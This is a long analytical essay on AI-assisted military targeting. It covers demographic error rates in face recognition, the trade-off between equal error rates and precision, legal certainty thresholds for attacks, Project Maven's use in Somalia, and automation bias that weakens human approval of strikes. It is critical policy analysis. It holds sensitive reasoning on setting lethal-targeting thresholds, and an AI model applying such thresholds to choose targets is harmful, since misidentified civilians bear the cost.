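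There is less evidence about disability. *PMMA* (2026) notes that few collections of street images label people with wheelchairs, walkers or canes separately. One specialised collection has more than 17,000 images, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out that they all come from indoor settings such as hospitals. A developer using only these collections could not establish how often a drone would miss a wheelchair user on a rubble-covered road.

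Differences in error rates between groups, measured on ordinary photographs, may not hold for a weapon's sensors. Skin colour should make little difference to a thermal camera, and it is not visible when a person is only six pixels tall. A wheelchair changes a person's outline in both thermal and low-resolution images. Disability may therefore affect a high-flying drone's errors more than skin colour does, although public debate has concentrated on race and sex.

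The most detailed recent figures come from face recognition. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that police use to search a national database. It compared pictures of 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, with about 180,000 police photographs. In 3,914 searches the volunteer was not in the database, so any match was false. The table shows the share of these searches that produced a false match at a match threshold of 0.8.

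| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

The figure for Black people combines very different figures for men and women. An audit that checked race and sex separately would have missed this difference.

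At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches for any group, but it missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had already raised the threshold after an earlier review in 2024. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. Some of the lost matches were presumably false, so the fall overstates how many useful leads police lost. An army that found fewer targets after a similar change might face the same pressure to reverse it.

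The Cognitec version dates from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and newer products do better. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the replacement can run accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports a 2026 test of Corsight's crowd-scanning software in which differences between groups were not statistically significant at two of the three thresholds considered. In American government tests, the leading programs still have slightly more false positives for non-white faces, but at rates below 0.5%, according to Policing Insight.

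These results make it unlikely that large racial gaps are unavoidable in face recognition, but they do not show that the gaps are zero. Although the Cognitec test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, the true rate could still be nearly 0.08%, or about 770 false matches per million people scanned. For Black women, who account for perhaps 590 of the searches, the rate could be as high as about 0.5%. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the pictures show the same volunteers.

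According to Essex Police (2026), two studies of Corsight's software both found it best at correctly identifying Black men, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. Better recognition is not always an advantage, because it makes a Black man on the watchlist more likely to be stopped than a white man on the same list.

A threshold that is fair for one program may be unfair for another. Campaigners complained that Essex Police had chosen a threshold from tests of a different company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. An army could make the same mistake if it updated its software and kept the old settings.

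### Why equal error rates and equal precision conflict

Even if the software detects fighters equally well in every group and wrongly flags the same share of civilians in each, its alerts can still be far less reliable for one group than for another.

The table compares the false-positive rate, the share of non-fighters wrongly flagged, with *precision*, the share of flagged people who are fighters. Groups A and B each have 10,000 members, with 1,000 fighters in A and 100 in B.

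| Setting | Group | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | A | 900 | 90 | 1% | 91% |
| Equal error rates | B | 90 | 99 | 1% | 48% |
| Equal precision | A | 900 | 90 | 1% | 91% |
| Equal precision | B | 90 | 9 | 0.09% | 91% |

When error rates are equal in both groups, more than half of the people flagged in group B are civilians, compared with 9% in group A. A stricter setting for group B makes these shares equal, but civilians in group A are then flagged at eleven times the rate of civilians in group B.

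Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of flagged people who are fighters, here called *p*, gives the false-positive rate *f*:

f = s × π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p.

If two groups have the same detection rate *s* and precision *p* but different shares of fighters π, their false-positive rates *f* must differ, unless the software makes no false alarms. Otherwise, *f* and *p* can both be equal across the groups only if *s* differs. In the example, the software could have a 1% false-positive rate and 48% precision in both groups if it found only 82 of group A's 1,000 fighters. No army would want to miss so many fighters, and missing them would not make any civilian safer.

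The conflict became widely known in 2016 because of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the two groups.

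A commander deciding whether to attack a person the targeting system has flagged needs to know the precision, because the presumption of civilian status depends on how much doubt there is about that person. Civilians in group A care about the false-positive rate, which measures their risk of being wrongly flagged. If the commander demands the same certainty about everyone, civilians in the group with more fighters will usually face a higher risk, as civilian men do in most wars.

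An army therefore cannot show that its system is fair by reporting only the measure on which it does well. It should publish both measures for each group, along with its estimate of π. That estimate may be biased. If an army searches group A more closely, it will find more of A's fighters and may overestimate how many A has.

The formula rules out equality on both measures, but a system could still meet minimum standards for every group. A state could require at least 95% precision and a false-positive rate below 0.1% in each group, and a good enough classifier could meet both requirements even if its figures differed between groups.

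### Data, thresholds and limits on use

SIPRI concludes that developers cannot remove bias entirely but can reduce the harm it causes. Its first remedy is data that represent the place where an army will use the system, including local minorities, dialects and family structures. Developers would have to collect much of this data from the people who live there, and some of the experts SIPRI consulted warned that this would require surveillance. It might make those people safer from mistakes but more exposed to arrest or persecution.

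The Sony benchmark avoids surveillance by relying on consent. It contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries or areas, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*. That averages about 25 people per country, far too few to represent the people of a particular valley. Its creators still found the work challenging and expensive, according to Nature Asia (2025). Consent is also less reliable when an army does the research, because people living under its control cannot easily refuse to take part.

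How much privacy people lose depends on which mistake the data are meant to prevent. To detect wheelchair users better, an army can film volunteers with wheelchairs, crutches and canes from a drone over its own training ground. To learn how many migrant workers use prepaid phones, it needs local information, but an anonymous survey might be enough. Tracking each person's calls and movements is much harder to justify as a way of reducing bias, especially since an army could use the same records to find targets.

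Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalise error rates, but the software would first have to determine each person's sex, ethnicity or disability, and would then be using that characteristic openly. A stricter threshold for everyone avoids this but would miss more fighters.

SIPRI also recommends testing for bias during legal reviews of new weapons, telling operators about the training data, and having them check the system's recommendations against other sources. Advisers who know the region could spot a bad assumption about phones or festivals before anyone writes it into a target profile. These measures are sensible, but SIPRI reports no trial of how many mistakes they prevent. Many military systems are also built on general-purpose models from private companies, and the models' developers may not know where an army will use them.

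Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature. Those limits would prevent most cases in which a weapon misclassifies a person as a threat, but they would not protect a disabled person who stayed behind near such an object if neither the weapon nor the commander had detected them.

Acheson raises the possibility that bias is deliberate. SIPRI's definition covers only unintended bias, and its remedies depend on armies wanting to correct it. Officials had chosen the American method of counting the dead, so better data would not have changed it. An auditor could have found that bias by reading the officials' instructions.

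## How much certainty is required, and compared with whom

Every classifier is sometimes wrong about people, so an army that uses one has to decide how much doubt it will accept before it attacks. Unlike a soldier, who can leave that limit vague, a programmer has to set it as a number. Defenders of such systems often say that a machine need only make fewer mistakes than soldiers do, but it is hard to check whether it does without knowing how often soldiers are wrong.

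### How states read "in case of doubt"

States do not apply Article 50's presumption of civilian status literally, which would forbid nearly every attack because some doubt about a person almost always remains. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, compare national positions in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (Articles of War, 2023). Britain applies the presumption only where there is "substantial doubt". Under Norway's manual, attackers weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking, while under the Australian and Danish manuals they give the person the benefit of the doubt.

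The ICRC's 2009 guidance also requires only as much certainty as an attacker can reasonably reach, not the standard of proof used in a criminal trial. This depends on the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people.

In the first edition of its Law of War Manual, published in 2015, the US Defense Department denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that fighters could exploit one by hiding among civilians. Many legal scholars called this an error, and in July 2023 the department reversed its position. Under the new text, set out in the 2024 paper *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual*, commanders must presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates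 otherwise, and speculation is not enough to overcome the presumption. In the manual's example, being a man of military age does not by itself make someone a target.

The practical change is smaller than it sounds, because commanders may still attack "even if they have some doubt", as long as they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. What is reasonable depends on the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The ICRC's guidance includes most of these factors, but not military advantage. On the American reading, an attacker may therefore need less certainty when the target is more valuable.

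Some lawyers still thought the revision went too far. Nasu and Watts point out that the diplomats who drafted Article 50 deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. They think the article applies only once an attacker has some reason for doubt, whereas the new manual treats everyone as a civilian until the evidence shows otherwise. Dunlap (2023) argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* that the change could endanger both civilians and warfighters. Michael Meier, a senior legal adviser to the US Army, welcomed the revision in Articles of War on the day of its release. He described the presumption as a starting point and wrote that no serious commentator argues that customary law requires it whenever there is any doubt.

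The text of the presumption appears unchanged since 2023, but the department has cut back the work that supported it. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the military's programme for reducing civilian harm. American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and the resulting criticism may lead to the programme being partly restored.

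None of these texts gives a percentage, and the American manual rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". There are good reasons not to set one, since soldiers do not calculate probabilities, the stakes differ from one attack to the next, and no court could establish whether a commander had been 90% or 95% sure. These reasons are weaker for software, which calculates a probability and keeps a record of it.

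### A threshold from the costs of error

Decision theory offers one way to choose the number. Let p be the probability that a person is a fighter, c₁ the cost of attacking a protected person, and c₂ the cost of sparing a fighter. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p)c₁, since it is a mistake only if the person is protected. Sparing him has an expected cost of pc₂. Attacking is the less costly choice only if

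(1 − p)c₁ < pc₂, which rearranges to p > c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

If killing a protected person is 19 times as bad as letting a fighter go, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. A ratio of 4 to 1 gives 0.8, and 99 to 1 gives 0.99. A threshold also implies a ratio, so anyone who sets Arkin's minimum certainty τ at 0.8 is implicitly treating killing a protected person as four times as bad as letting a fighter go.

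The formula leaves out the option to keep watching, which attackers often have. Suppose c₁ is 19, c₂ is 1, and ten more minutes of observation would settle the question but add a loss of 0.1. Attacking immediately is better than waiting only if (1 − p) × 19 is less than 0.1, so p must exceed about 0.995. If p is between 0.1 and 0.995, waiting is best. This supports Arkin's claim that a robot's ability to hold fire is valuable, and it means that 0.95 is too low a threshold whenever the attacker can learn more with little loss.

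A more basic objection is that a person who has done nothing to lose his protection has a right not to be attacked, however great the military advantage. The formula lets a large enough advantage override that right. If c₁ stays at 19 and the suspect may be a senior commander, whose escape is also given a weight of 19, the threshold falls to 0.5. A civilian who resembles a commander therefore has much less protection than one who resembles a private.

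The law allows attackers to weigh the deaths of civilian bystanders against military advantage, but it bans direct attacks on civilians whatever the advantage. An attacker who accepts less certainty for more valuable targets applies that weighing to the choice of whom to attack. Supporters of a right not to be attacked cannot demand complete certainty without opposing all attacks, but they can demand a minimum level of certainty that stays the same however valuable the target is. An exception for someone who seems about to kill is easier to defend than one for a valuable target, because others may die if the attacker waits.

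### When 0.95 does not mean 0.95

Any threshold protects people only if the system's stated probabilities are accurate, and they may become inaccurate when an army moves the system to a place with a different proportion of fighters. Suppose developers test a classifier on a population in which half the people are fighters, and 95% of the people it scores at 0.95 are fighters. Evidence that produces this score multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 19. In a village where one adult in twenty is a fighter, those odds start at 1 to 19, so the same evidence makes them even, and an adult the system still scores at 0.95 has a 0.5 probability of being a fighter.

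Developers can correct for this if they know the share of fighters in the new place, but it is harder to correct for terrain, weather or customs that are new to the software. The first models in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone footage and other images, had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain under uncertain conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites these figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Current models are much better, but these results show that a score from one setting can be a poor guide to performance in another.

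Even an accurate score for a single image can understate the risk, because a weapon examines the same person many times. Suppose that software mislabels a civilian as a fighter on 3% of its looks, that these errors are independent, and that one positive result is enough to fire. The weapon then has a 46% chance of attacking him within twenty looks. Requiring several looks to agree would reduce the risk considerably if the errors were independent. But it would help less in practice, because a ladle that resembles a rifle in one frame will often resemble one in the next.

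### How often people are wrong

Investigations of American air strikes show that people also make serious identification errors. On 29 August 2021, drone operators in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the containers he had loaded held water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias, among other failures. The long observation did not correct the error because the operators interpreted each new observation to fit what they already believed.

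In 2021, Azmat Khan of the *New York Times* examined the military's reports on civilian casualties and visited many of the sites. The military had attributed 4% of cases to misidentification, but at the sites Khan visited it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia Caused Over 3,300 Civilian Casualties* describes a wider investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told its investigators that failures to identify civilians contributed to many of the deaths. Forces often strike at night or around dawn, when a suspect is easier to find at home but his family is likely to be there too.

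These records count mistakes that led to harm. Nobody records how often soldiers looked at a civilian and correctly held fire, so the share of civilians they misclassify is unknown. There is therefore no human figure to compare with a machine's false-positive rate.

Experiments can supply the missing denominator, though only for simplified tasks. In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues had volunteers play a video game in which they had a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot men holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone. Players shot armed men faster if the men were Black, and decided to spare unarmed men faster if they were white. When players had less time, their mistakes showed the same bias. In a later study, police officers were more accurate than civilians and their errors showed less bias, although their reaction times still did. Training evidently helps, but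 the game tests only whether a player can recognise a gun quickly. A soldier who recognised every gun but treated carrying one as proof of fighting would still shoot an armed man guarding his goats.

Arkin relies on a different kind of evidence. Arkin (2014), in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, cites a survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq, which the Army Surgeon General's office published in 2006:

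| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the two groups reported mistreating noncombatants or unnecessarily damaging property, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to report unethical behaviour.

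The survey measures attitudes and self-reported conduct. A soldier who thinks that every noncombatant should be treated as an insurgent may still be excellent at recognising noncombatants. The figures support Arkin's claim that anger and prejudice endanger civilians, but they don't include a human recognition rate to compare with a machine's.

The closest thing to a direct comparison between humans and machines is about identifying equipment. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) still puts the figure at roughly 60%, citing Defense Department data. Newer vision models may now match the soldiers, but tanks are among the easiest military targets to define, and these figures don't cover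 the classification of people.

### Whether the average soldier is the right standard

Even with a good measurement of human error, evaluators would still have to decide which people to compare the system with. A frightened nineteen-year-old soldier at a checkpoint, an analyst with a day of footage and a lawyer with a full intelligence file will have very different error rates, so a developer who can choose among them can make almost any system look good.

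The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, rather than to match the average soldier. If a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than either alone, an army that could use both cannot justify using the machine alone by showing that it makes fewer mistakes than an unaided soldier.

A comparison of error rates leaves out the number of attacks. A machine that halves the error rate but triples the number of attacks causes 50% more mistakes. A software error can also occur in every copy at once, whereas one soldier's bad judgement is usually limited to that soldier and his unit.

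The human standard is still appropriate when an attack will happen anyway and a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers who would otherwise carry it out. Insisting on perfection in that case would mean more civilian deaths. Arkin's proposals are close to this case, since he would use robots alongside soldiers for specialised missions such as clearing rooms, in wars between states but not in counterinsurgency. The comparison is a much weaker defence of attacks that nobody would have made without the machine.

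### Somalia before and after Maven

Namir Shabibi's study for the monitoring group Airwars looks at what happened after AI arrived in an actual campaign. According to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the US military introduced Maven's software at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. He compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the results:

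| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the additional deaths and the higher average for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

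The study cannot show that Maven caused the increase, because it had no comparison group and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Other things also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

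The certainty required therefore fell at about the time the software arrived, and a lower threshold alone could have produced more strikes and more mistakes. The two causes may have worked together, since Maven was meant to find more targets faster, and looser rules allow an army to attack more of what it finds. Shabibi cautiously concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced harm. That is right, although the looser rules could have hidden a modest benefit. If the Pentagon disclosed which strikes used Maven, researchers could compare assisted and unassisted strikes under the same rules.

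### Whether human approval corrects the machine

Governments often answer worries about machine error by promising that a person will approve each attack. This helps only if the person rejects the machine's wrong recommendations, and experiments suggest that people often accept them.

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. These students missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

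Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed volunteers a quick series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then one of the pictures again without its mark. The volunteers had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers reversed most of their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

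The volunteers were not trained officers, and the task depended more on memory than on judging a scene, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a command post. Deference also varies with how much people know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Some training in AI could therefore worsen an operator's performance before further training improves it.

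A reviewer's deference to the system can remove most of the value of a review. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer working alone would recognise 70 of the mistakes. If he defers to the system in 60% of the cases where he would have disagreed, he stops only 28 of the 100 mistaken attacks, and the other 72 go ahead with human approval.

An army could measure how well human reviewers catch targeting errors by adding known false targets to their queue and counting how many they reject. Airports already test security screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Without such a test, we may know that a human approved every strike, and therefore who is responsible, but not how many errors the approval prevented.

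Human approval of an attack can miss a mistake about who is being targeted. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the survivor, Barakat, said that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is correct, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people in it were misidentified.

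In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood beside a naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Citing former officials and others familiar with the campaign, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. People would also have reviewed the target in the day or two before the strike. An internet search by a machine might have caught the error. The case concerns a building and not a person's status, but it shows that an approval adds little if it relies on the same outdated file as the original decision. It also suggests that having software check people's decisions may sometimes be more useful than the reverse.

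The pace of attacks limits how much checking anyone can do. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas), the retired general Michael Kurilla describes a system that let American forces attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Checking a thousand targets independently for an hour each would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, one person could approve all thousand in under six hours. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

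American targeting doctrine now anticipates a smaller role for humans. The Pentagon revised its targeting guidance in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters saw the document, and NDTV carries their report. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war may require complete autonomy. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever tools they use.

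The change from approving attacks to monitoring them alters what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If an attack needs approval, a reviewer who is unsure or runs out of time leaves the suspect alive, as the presumption of civilian status requires when there is serious doubt. If the machine proceeds unless someone stops it, the same hesitation lets the attack go ahead. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The directive still in force requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Lyngaas notes, leaves open what is appropriate.
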